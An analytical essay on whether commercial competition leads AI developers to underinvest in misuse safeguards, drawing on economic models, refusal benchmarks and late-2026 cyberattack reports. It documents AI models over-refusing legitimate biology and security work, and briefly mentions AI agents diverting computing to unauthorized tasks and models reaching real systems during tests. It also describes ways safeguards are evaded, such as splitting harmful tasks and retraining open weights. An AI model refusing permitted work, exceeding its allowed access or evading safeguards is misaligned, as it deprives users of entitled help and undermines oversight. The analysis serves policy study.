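# Commercial Competition and the Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI

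## Dual-use AI and the ways developers limit misuse

A technology is dual-use when the same capability can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Much of modern AI is dual-use. A model that helps a chemist look for medicines can also help someone look for poisons, and a model that finds security holes for engineers to fix can find them for intruders too. Misuse is harm that a person does deliberately with an AI system, and a misuse safeguard is anything a developer does to make such harm harder. Safeguards take money and time, and the companies that build the most capable models compete for the same customers. Some researchers argue that this competition leads AI companies to spend too little on preventing misuse.

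### The Urbina case

A well-known demonstration of dual use in AI came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that designs medicines. The organizers of a Swiss arms-control conference had invited the company to explain how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. To prepare, Fabio Urbina and colleagues had their software, which normally avoids toxic molecules, search for them instead. Within hours it had proposed some 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a nerve agent, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

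Nobody made any of the molecules, so the exercise is no evidence that the new ones would have worked as poisons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, attributes the hazard to how little it took to redirect a tool built for therapy. Urbina found it unsettling that the work was so ordinary. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," he said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

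The researchers had spent decades using computers to improve human health, but they wrote of misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us." Their training had not covered it, machine-learning research did not require them to consider it, and no rival had pushed them to cut corners. Developers can evidently neglect misuse without competitive pressure, so a neglected safeguard is not by itself evidence of such pressure. One remedy the researchers proposed was to offer models through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside users send requests to a model that stays on its owner's computers. Commercial AI companies now sell much of their service this way.

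### Misuse and its neighbors

Misuse is only one way AI can do harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) starts from the common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. A criminal who uses synthetic audio to defraud people is misusing AI. If a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone, the harm is an accident because nobody intended it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk to these risks, in which AI changes the situation people face so that even competent and well-meaning people make more dangerous decisions. Their main example is nuclear deterrence. If AI allowed one state to track another's hidden missiles, the second state might feel pressed to escalate early in a crisis, even though no system had malfunctioned or been misused.

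Loss of control is a separate risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, the report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. Smaller episodes since then suggest what the early stages might look like. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world computer systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

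The categories overlap in practice. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to show what people miss when they look only at the last link in a causal chain. The same applies to misuse. The last link is a criminal, but a company earlier in the chain considered its rivals when it decided how much to spend on stopping criminals.

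### The main safeguards

Developers can limit misuse at several points, from the choice of training data to the moment a user receives an answer. The first is data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous material, such as certain virology papers, before training so that the model never learns from it. Bengio and colleagues find that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. Filters make mistakes on collections as large as the internet, and whether a document is harmful depends on context. Some of the material they remove would also have been useful to people developing vaccines.

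Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Human raters score the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers then attack their own model and train it to withstand those attacks. Nearly all leading models are trained this way, but attackers can still get past the training. One crowdsourced effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading systems. The success rate of attacks has been falling, but Bengio and colleagues still call it relatively high. Attackers can exploit dual use by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and asking for each separately, so that no single request gives the model a reason to refuse.

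Request classifiers are separate programs that scan what users send and what the model returns, and block whatever looks dangerous. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective at reducing misuse, though they require extra computing and skilled attackers can still sometimes get past them.

However, a classifier works from text, and a question about how a virus enters human cells reads the same whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or from someone who intends harm. Identity checks give the developer some information about who is asking and let it ban people who abuse the service. Trusted-user access builds on these checks by giving vetted biologists or security engineers capabilities that the public version withholds. Google DeepMind, for example, restricts AlphaProteo, a system that designs proteins, to selected researchers. The obvious weakness is that a customer with a clean record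 can resell access to someone who would not pass the checks.

In a staged release, the developer offers a model to a small group, then to progressively larger ones, and checks for problems before each expansion. A developer can also withhold the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. If the developer keeps them private, users can reach the model only through an app or an API, and the developer can monitor and block use, or correct or withdraw the model. Since every safeguard has weaknesses, developers usually combine several, hoping that each will stop some of the misuse that the others miss.

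Most of these safeguards can be bypassed or removed once a model's weights are public, because anyone can download, run and alter the model. Classifiers and identity checks run on the developer's servers, so a person running a private copy can leave them out. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a user can undo it by training the model further on harmful examples. A developer using a staged release can no longer halt it, because nobody can recall the copies. Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, though not motivated ones.

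Data filtering holds up best because a user cannot reactivate knowledge the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defenses added afterward. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that even versions retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. But a user who has the missing material can still try to teach it to the model, and researchers cannot yet reliably measure how well such defenses resist a real attacker.

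Despite these risks, open weights are not a mistake in general. They let researchers inspect models, let hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and give poorer countries access to systems they could not afford to build. Theft of a model's weights would bring the dangers of open release with few of these benefits. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case involving a leading model.

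### Who competes, and for what

Companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability are usually called frontier developers. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest models available to the public. Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft also build their own models. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, have become especially important suppliers of open-weight models.

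AI developers make money in different ways. Anthropic and OpenAI depend mainly on subscriptions and on API fees that grow with use. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses, while Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba sell cloud computing, and these older businesses can fund an AI division through years of losses. A company that offers a model as a free download earns nothing from it directly, but it can charge for hosting the model or for a better version, or use the free one to attract customers to its other services. The resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and developers spend that money before any customer pays. They therefore have good reason to want many customers early, and a safeguard that delays a launch or turns people away makes that harder.

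### Misuse at the end of 2026

The clearest current evidence of misuse concerns cyberattacks. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers rely on what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them quickly, cheaply and without tiring. Security professionals originally designed such software to test defenses, so it is dual-use. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) names Artex as the main framework and links it to an October breach at the European Commission.

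The NCSC says these attacks cost little partly because attackers use cheap, capable open models or buy access from illegal API resellers. A private copy of an open model runs without the developer's classifiers, and resold access hides the real user from identity checks.

American agencies describe much the same thing. The FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. Earlier that week, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI sees a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). It wants organizations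 to respond with automatic containment and human approval of payments.

"Marked" and "numerous" are not counts, and the nearest official number covers all attacks, with or without AI. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the UK was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate that had held fairly steady since the previous October. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) notes that, as late as November 3, experts had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Reports may have lagged behind events, or attackers may have switched to AI faster than the total damage had grown. The NCSC stresses that attackers are exploiting old weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Its *The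 impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will very probably make attackers faster and more efficient, and let them work at larger scale, without changing what they want.

The evidence on biology that Bengio and colleagues review comes from tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In one study, models without the relevant safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone on tasks that stood in for steps toward acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they used small samples and weaker models. Researchers mostly have to use harmless substitute tasks because testing the actual steps could break national laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. Some experts maintain that the need for equipment and regulated materials, along with the difficulty of the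 procedures, still stops most novices.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic released models under heavier safeguards because they could not rule out dangerous capabilities, and Google DeepMind added protections after a model triggered one of its early-warning alerts. Specialized biological tools get far less attention, and a survey of 375 of them found safeguards of any kind in only 3%. All of this evidence predates December 2025. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, so the test scores probably understate what current models can do.

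### The argument in five premises

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, made the case that competition can lead AI companies to underinvest in safety, security and social benefit. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Applied to misuse, and joined to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point about structure, the argument runs as follows:

1. **Harm falls on outsiders.** The victims of misuse are mostly neither the developer nor its paying customers, so their losses do not enter the price of the product.
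2. **Safeguards are costly.** They use up staff, computing and time, and they turn away some legitimate users.
3. **Rivals gain from a cautious firm's restraint.** Customers whom one company refuses or keeps waiting can go to another, and the first company to market may keep an advantage.
4. **Restraint by one firm removes only part of the danger.** An attacker whom one developer shuts out can try another developer's model or download an open one.
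5. **Existing correctives are weak.** Buyers can rarely judge how safe a model is, and neither liability law nor regulation makes developers bear enough of the harm.

If all five premises hold, each developer will spend less on safeguards than the developers would choose together, and less than the public would want. The fourth premise matters mainly for companies that care about more than profit, because it reduces how much good a given sacrifice does. A company that cared only about profit would not mind whether its restraint protected anyone. Askell and colleagues find it implausible that AI companies care only about profit, and they adopt the assumption as a kind of worst case.

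The advantage of being first is also uncertain. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that latecomers often do better. If that holds for AI, developers have less to gain from skipping safeguards to reach the market sooner.

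## Why the cost of misuse falls mostly on outsiders

The argument's first premise is that misuse of an AI model mostly harms people who aren't its customers. If a model gives a paying customer bad legal advice, the customer can complain, ask for a refund or switch to another company. The seller loses money, so it has a reason to fix the fault. A fraudster who uses the same model to write convincing scam emails has no reason to complain, because the model did what they wanted. The person who lost their savings to the scam was never a customer, so they can't put financial pressure on the seller by cancelling a subscription.

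### When markets reward safety

Economists generally accept that market forces push companies to make their products safer, but Askell and colleagues point out that this depends on information. The company has to know how safe its product is, and so do buyers, either before they buy or from seeing what happens to others. Buyers who care about safety then avoid a dangerous product or pay less for it, and the company loses sales and reputation. In a well-functioning market where everyone had perfect information, companies would spend the right amount on product safety.

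This reasoning works best when the buyer is also the potential victim. Economists call an uncompensated cost to people outside a transaction an externality, and the product's price doesn't include it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who bought the car. Drivers share the pedestrians' interest in working brakes, but a person who buys access to a model to defraud people wants the harm to happen.

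Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, finds that market forces do much to prevent the first kind. Firms have much less reason to prevent harm to third parties, such as pollution, unless the law makes them pay for it. Trout leaves out deliberate misuse because wrongdoers cannot insure themselves against their own crimes. But to the developer, the victim of a scam is also a third party, like someone harmed by a factory's pollution.

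In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count legal burdens, insurance and the later expense of strengthening defenses among the costs of a cyberattack, along with what the attacker takes. They argue that these costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and that developers do not fully account for them when deciding whether to release a model and who may use it.

Developers have even less incentive to prevent harm when it is spread across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. They call this a typical market failure because the victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product.

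### What buyers and developers do not know

Buyers who want a safe model still have trouble recognizing one. Passengers cannot inspect the software that flies their plane, and Askell and colleagues expect buyers of complex AI systems to have similar difficulty. Even specialists struggle to explain why a neural network produces a particular answer. Buyers could wait to see which models cause harm, but that exposes everyone to those harms in the meantime, and some are irreversible. Developers know what problems came up during development and how a model did in internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays private. Developers can also be wrong about their own models, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety even if it means well.

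Better information would probably help less with misuse than with accidents. A hospital that learned its model often misread X-rays would stop using it. If the hospital learned instead that fraudsters found the model useful, it would have much less reason to switch, since the fraud does not affect its patients. The fraudsters could use the same information to choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

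### A worked example

The gap between private and public interest can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year and lowers the annual chance, from 2% to 1%, that someone will use the developer's model to do $5 billion of harm to outsiders. Expected harm falls from $100 million a year to $50 million, so the safeguard saves outsiders $50 million a year and costs the developer $10 million.

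Now suppose the developer would bear 5% of the harm through lost customers, fines and damages. The safeguard would cut its own expected loss from $5 million a year to $2.5 million. A developer that cares only about profit will not spend $10 million on the safeguard to save $2.5 million. This developer has no rivals, so competition plays no part in the decision.

In general, such a developer buys a safeguard only if

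*share of the harm it bears × reduction in probability × size of the harm > cost of the safeguard*

Here the developer would buy the safeguard only if its share of the loss exceeded 20%, meaning that it expected to lose more than $1 billion from the disaster rather than $250 million. If the safeguard cost only $2 million, the developer would buy it even at a 5% share. The externality therefore leads developers to buy too few safeguards, but they still buy some, so the existence of safeguards does not refute the premise.

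The example also assumes that the developer knows the probabilities, but Faivre and Cen note that it is hard to forecast which capabilities people will exploit, or who will do so. Suppose the developer wrongly believes that the safeguard only cuts the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%. The developer would then expect the safeguard to prevent $5 million of harm a year, and would reject it even if the developer had to pay for all of the harm. Making developers pay more does not correct this kind of mistake.

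One complication is that developers do not capture all the good their products do, either. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, start with a developer that has no rival and must decide whether to release a model now or test it first. If the model is safe, the developer earns a profit of 1 and its users gain a further benefit *C*. If it is unsafe, society suffers harm *D*, of which the developer pays only *L*. The developer's choice matches the best choice for society when

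*D / L = 1 + C*

If a developer's share of the harm equals its share of the benefit, it discounts both by the same factor. A developer that bears 5% of the harm would choose the right release date if it also captured 5% of the benefit, and would be too cautious if it captured less.

This matters for decisions that disadvantage users, such as delaying or withholding a model. It does not change the result of the worked example, because there the developer pays the full $10 million and users give up nothing. Many real safeguards both cost the developer money and inconvenience some users.

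### Customers, investors, staff and reputation

The 5% in the example is an assumption, and several groups can push the real figure higher. Business customers are one such group, because many of the companies that criminals attack also buy AI. Askell and colleagues observe that a developer will not treat harm to itself or its customers as external, though it may still give that harm too little weight. A bank that fears AI-assisted break-ins would like its AI supplier to keep criminals out. But canceling its contract would not make the bank safer, because the criminals would still have the model. It is easier for the bank to buy the best product available and hope that other customers pressure the supplier.

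*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes a similar problem for investors. It presents an economic model of AI agents that divert computing capacity to an unauthorized task. The more capacity the agents divert across the economy, the greater the risk of a loss that hits many firms at once. Each investor accounts for its own exposure to that loss but treats the probability as fixed, so investors together do too little to reduce that probability. The model covers misaligned AI rather than misuse, but the same logic could apply to a shareholder in a company whose models add slightly to the general level of cybercrime.

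Staff and managers often care about misuse for its own sake. Askell and colleagues note that technology employees have shown strong concern about their products' effects on society, and warn that assuming companies care only about profit can become self-fulfilling. They cite Microsoft as an example of a worried company. In 2018 it argued that facial recognition could be used to invade privacy and suppress political speech, and it called for regulation requiring companies to invest in reducing such risks. That request suggests that Microsoft's concern was real and that it did not expect companies to do enough voluntarily.

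Reputation may matter more. Trout's review of the economic literature finds that a firm's reputation can often make up for what buyers don't know about a product's safety, though the effect weakens as the number of firms grows or their products become more alike. AI developers also partly share a reputation. Trout compares a major AI disaster to the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident because such a disaster would damage the whole industry. Each developer would therefore be harmed by other developers' carelessness and receive only part of the benefit of its own care.

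There is some evidence that reputation already gives developers a reason to care about misuse. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) finds that the risks AI companies disclose are almost all about malicious use, and that the companies neglect harm from ordinary commercial use, such as chatbots that users find addictive. If developers had no reason to care about outsiders, we would expect them to say little about misuse and more about harm to their own customers. Companies may be more willing to discuss misuse because they can blame it on a criminal, whereas the harm from an addictive chatbot would be blamed on their product.

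Talking about misuse also costs less than preventing it. Strauss and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on people who had used its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks. In their view, Anthropic did not then invest proportionately in research on safeguards for models already in use. But their data end in March 2025, before several developers released models with stronger safeguards against biological misuse. Those safeguards are hard to explain if developers care only about profit and misuse costs them almost nothing.

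### Tsoy's model of competition and safety

The claim that misuse mostly harms outsiders looks weakest when a business that uses AI suffers directly from its failures. Tsoy (2026) analyzes such a market in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. A provider sells access to a language model to several firms that compete for the same consumers. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use the model in customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveler unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly.

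The provider moves first and decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting data for extra training. It then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, and finally how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale is

*a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* determines how much accidents add to it. *k* is the agency's own safety data, and *n* is the provider's. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because it is less relevant to the agency's business. The exponent *β* sets how quickly more data reduces accidents.

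A safer chatbot lowers an agency's cost per sale, so the agency can sell more. Part of its extra profit comes from the savings, and part comes from customers it takes from other agencies. The industry gains nothing from the second part, because the other agencies lose the same amount. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit.

In an industry of five agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency that makes its chatbot safer gains $2.33 for every $1 the industry gains as a whole. The other four agencies together lose $1.33.

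More competition does not always mean more safety, because it also reduces each agency's sales and profits, and with them the return on a safer chatbot. In the model, each agency aims for less safety as the number of agencies grows. Maximum industry profit is also a low standard, because it ignores consumers. Once Tsoy counts consumers' gains, the five agencies invest too much only if their services are fairly close substitutes.

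The provider has the opposite problem. Its safety work benefits every agency, and it pays the full cost of that work but recovers only part of the gain through the higher fees it negotiates. With a flat subscription fee and equal bargaining power, it gets half. The agencies would pay for more safety if they acted together, but each bargains separately, after the provider has already invested. The provider may therefore invest too little, although strong competition among the agencies can offset some of the shortfall by making them value safety more.

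Tsoy also considers a market with several providers, where fees fall but investment in safety stays the same, as long as switching providers is costly. If the agencies use an open-weight model instead, total investment is generally lower because no provider does safety work for all of them.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk, which is its main limitation for studying misuse. It covers lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer as training data grows. An appendix adds harm to consumers, but no part of the model includes people who neither buy nor sell the service.

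### Which kinds of misuse fit the model

Some misuse is much like the travel agencies' problem. A customer who tricks a chatbot into granting a refund costs the agency money, and a user who gets it to produce racist abuse and posts a screenshot damages the agency's reputation. In both cases, a paying business bears the loss, knows whose model failed, and sees enough incidents to tell whether a new version does better. Markets should handle this kind of misuse fairly well, because the business can demand a safer model and the provider can charge for one.

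The victims of AI-generated sexual images of real people are outsiders, but a company that offers an image generator under its own brand may also lose customers if the press connects it to such images. This risk is smaller for a company that nobody can link to the images.

When an intruder buys model access directly from the developer to carry out a cyberattack, there is no downstream firm to suffer and complain. The company under attack usually has no contract with the developer and may not be able to tell which model the intruder used, especially when attackers run private copies of open models or buy access from resellers, as many did in late 2026.

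Tsoy's model fits a biological attack least well. Such an attack might happen once or never, so a developer could not count incidents and watch them decline as safeguards improve. Most of the victims would have no connection to the product. Faivre and Cen add that a catastrophic risk does harm even if the catastrophe never happens, because people live in fear of it and society spends money on precautions. The price of a model doesn't reflect those harms either.

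## What misuse safeguards cost a developer

The second premise, that safeguards are costly, is easy to accept, but the costs are harder to measure. A safeguard can use computing power, turn away customers, reduce a model's capability or take up time. Screening requests for signs of misuse has become much cheaper since 2025. Refusing requests is still expensive when the customer is a biologist or security engineer whose work resembles an attacker's.

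### Computing power

The most detailed figures are for the classifiers that screen requests to Anthropic's Claude models for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations.

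*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. As Claude writes, it produces internal numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A small program called a probe checks these numbers for signs of dangerous content, which takes almost no extra computation because Claude has already produced them. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A separate classifier examines an exchange only if the probe finds something suspicious. In a month-long trial on real Claude traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the separate classifier, and the whole system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal.

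The new system needs 3.5% as much extra computing as the old one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would pay about $10 million extra for the new system, compared with $237 million for the old one.

Refusals probably fell by less than the 87% implied by the two published rates, 0.38% and 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the new system's rate is about a third lower than that.

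Google took a similar approach in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Its probe passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model, and the combination outperforms the larger model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, according to *Exstill* (2026), a review of how developers screen traffic. But misuse that the probe misses never reaches the larger model.

Some monitoring is still expensive. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI reports a significant computing cost from monitoring its Astra model whenever the model uses tools for outside customers. OpenAI is checking for misbehavior by the model rather than misuse by people, but a developer that wanted to catch long, automated cyberattacks would have a similar amount of activity to check.

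### Legitimate work refused

An average of one refusal in 2,000 queries can hide much higher rates for some users. If all of those refusals fell on biologists and chemists who sent 1% of the queries, they would have 5% of their queries refused. If they used an AI agent for ten-step tasks, and a refusal at any step ended the task, a 5% chance of refusal at each step would stop 40% of their tasks.

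*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse requests in protein design, where researchers increasingly use AI agents for multi-step tasks. Its 141 prompts came in sets of three, each asking for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Refusal rates across the 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. They depended heavily on which company supplied the model, and Anthropic's models were much more likely to refuse than others. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals had the same reason code, which suggests that they came from a standard filter and not from the models judging each case.

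*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether refusals stopped dangerous work. It ran 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a biological hazard. The systems refused 7% to 74% of the tasks from published research and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused a larger share of the tasks from published research.

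Two of the tasks suggest why requests were refused. One is a request for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which antivenom researchers might need, and the word "toxin" could trigger a filter. The other is a request for help producing an unnamed protein that can be identified as a toxin only from the attached sequence file. Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model could reason about the task. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the published tasks for GPT-5.5, while the model declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues chose tasks with plenty of alarming vocabulary, so most biologists would meet fewer refusals. They also don't regard every published task as perfectly safe.

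A customer whose request is refused may find that a competitor's model answers it for less money. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, wrote a report for $2.15, which Quick, a molecular biologist, graded at 75%. An open-weight DeepSeek model wrote one for five cents that earned 85%. One question is too few to rank the models, but a researcher refused by Opus 5.5 would have little reason to wait for Anthropic to fix its filter.

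Security engineers have similar complaints. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer networks in a national competition. Models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyze malicious software and 43.8% of requests to harden a system, which means removing its weaknesses before an intruder can use them. The models also refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization, compared with 11.6% of the others, perhaps because attackers often claim to be authorized too.

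Newer models refuse much of this work by design. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work," although the company is trying to reduce mistaken blocks on secure coding. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes an engineer who asked Claude to look for simple security holes in his own project. Claude found one that he could fix with a single line, but then the safeguards stopped the work, even though Anthropic's usage policy allows people to test their own systems. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model.

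### Why better filters only partly help

Some of these refusals are mistakes that don't make the model safer, so a developer could remove them without losing any protection. Weidener and colleagues scored each model on how well it separated risky prompts from benign ones. Grok 4.20 scored highest, though it ranked only seventh in total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without detecting more of the risky prompts.

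Other refusals are harder to remove because the same answer helps both defenders and attackers. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says in Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) that exploiting a bug can be a key step in confirming that it is real and worth fixing. A model that refuses to write the exploit hinders that check, but one that writes it for a defender can also give a working attack to an attacker who sends the same request.

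Even a closer look at a user may not show whether they intend harm. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 35 research efforts over 30 days that might have supported biological weapons. Some of the users had hidden the purpose of their work. But McPhillips (2026) reported in CNN's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company could not be certain whether the users intended harm or were doing legitimate science. The users in the five cases Anthropic described in detail were working scientists.

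### Trusted access and identity checks

Developers try to recover some of the lost business through trusted-access schemes, which verify who the user is. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers, which give vetted security professionals its most capable models with fewer blocks. In return, users accept closer monitoring, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. For chemistry and biology, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also allows the company to exempt trusted users from its classifiers.

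These schemes can considerably reduce the business a developer loses to a strict public filter. A hospital's security team that would otherwise leave can apply for access, so the developer keeps the customer without loosening the filter. But applicants must identify themselves, describe their work and wait for a decision, and some will not bother. When Claude referred KIberblick's engineer to the program, he switched models instead.

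Other customers join the relaxed programs and remain dissatisfied. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told Begeek that even inside them, answers were inconsistent and limits changed almost daily. He says this drives serious researchers to models they can download. Paolo Stagno of CrowdFense called the vetting infantilizing. But he also prefers local models for finding vulnerabilities because he does not want sensitive discoveries to leak through a cloud service, so dropping the checks would not win back all of his business.

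There is no good estimate of how many customers identity checks drive away. Complaints come from people who care enough to speak up, but a person who sees the application form and closes the page may leave no trace. The loss is probably smallest among large companies, which already sign contracts and undergo checks by suppliers. Independent researchers and small firms have less time for paperwork and may find it harder to prove what they do.

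### Lost capability: Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on classifiers or identity checks, so it may have to make the model itself less capable. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. During development, Moonshot found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

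To measure the effect, Moonshot tested two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

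This sacrifice looks large if measured by failures, because the cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It looks smaller compared with the model's gain over K3. Without the cut, K3.1 Pro would have improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points, and Moonshot gave up 9.5 of those, or about a sixth.

The commercial loss looks small. Most customers for a coding model want working software, and K3.1 Pro still scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Kimi's announcement lists scores of 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Filtering may still have reduced K3.1 Pro's ordinary coding ability, since the unfiltered version might have scored higher. The model is also worse at finding flaws for customers who use it to check their own software.

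The cut probably does not protect much either. TechInformed reported that British and American government testers had already found K3, a much weaker model than K3.1 Pro, "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had a foothold in the network. An attacker who fails with one flaw can also try another, so a lower success rate may slow an attack rather than prevent it.

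AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was narrower: it did not want open weights to push the frontier of hacking ability. By that standard, the cut had some effect, because the unfiltered model would have beaten the 85.7% that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored on Moonshot's test, and the released model did not.

Much of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability survived when Moonshot removed the security material, because hacking relies on the same understanding of software as ordinary programming. To bring the model back to K3's level, the company would probably have had to remove some of the coding skill that its customers pay for.

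### Do cheap safeguards remove the dilemma?

The fall in computing costs supports an objection to the whole argument. If a safeguard adds only 1% to the cost of running a model, a developer hardly has to choose between safety and profit. The developer in the worked example would have bought its safeguard at a fifth of the price, so a 29-fold fall in computing costs could change many such decisions.

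The objection is strong for classifiers that detect a few kinds of weapons and rarely affect other users. A large company can manage the remaining expense of building them. Cunningham and colleagues' final system was tested with about 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, roughly a year's work for one person. That figure excludes the work of building the system, and the paper has 29 authors. Smaller developers would have to spread the expense over fewer customers, but they can now copy a published design.

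The claim that safeguards cost developers little is weaker for cybersecurity, where a filter that runs in a fraction of a second can still lose the developer a customer by blocking legitimate work. K3.1 Pro scores less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, so some engineers will choose whichever model refuses less. A cheaper classifier won't keep them unless it also wrongly blocks fewer requests.

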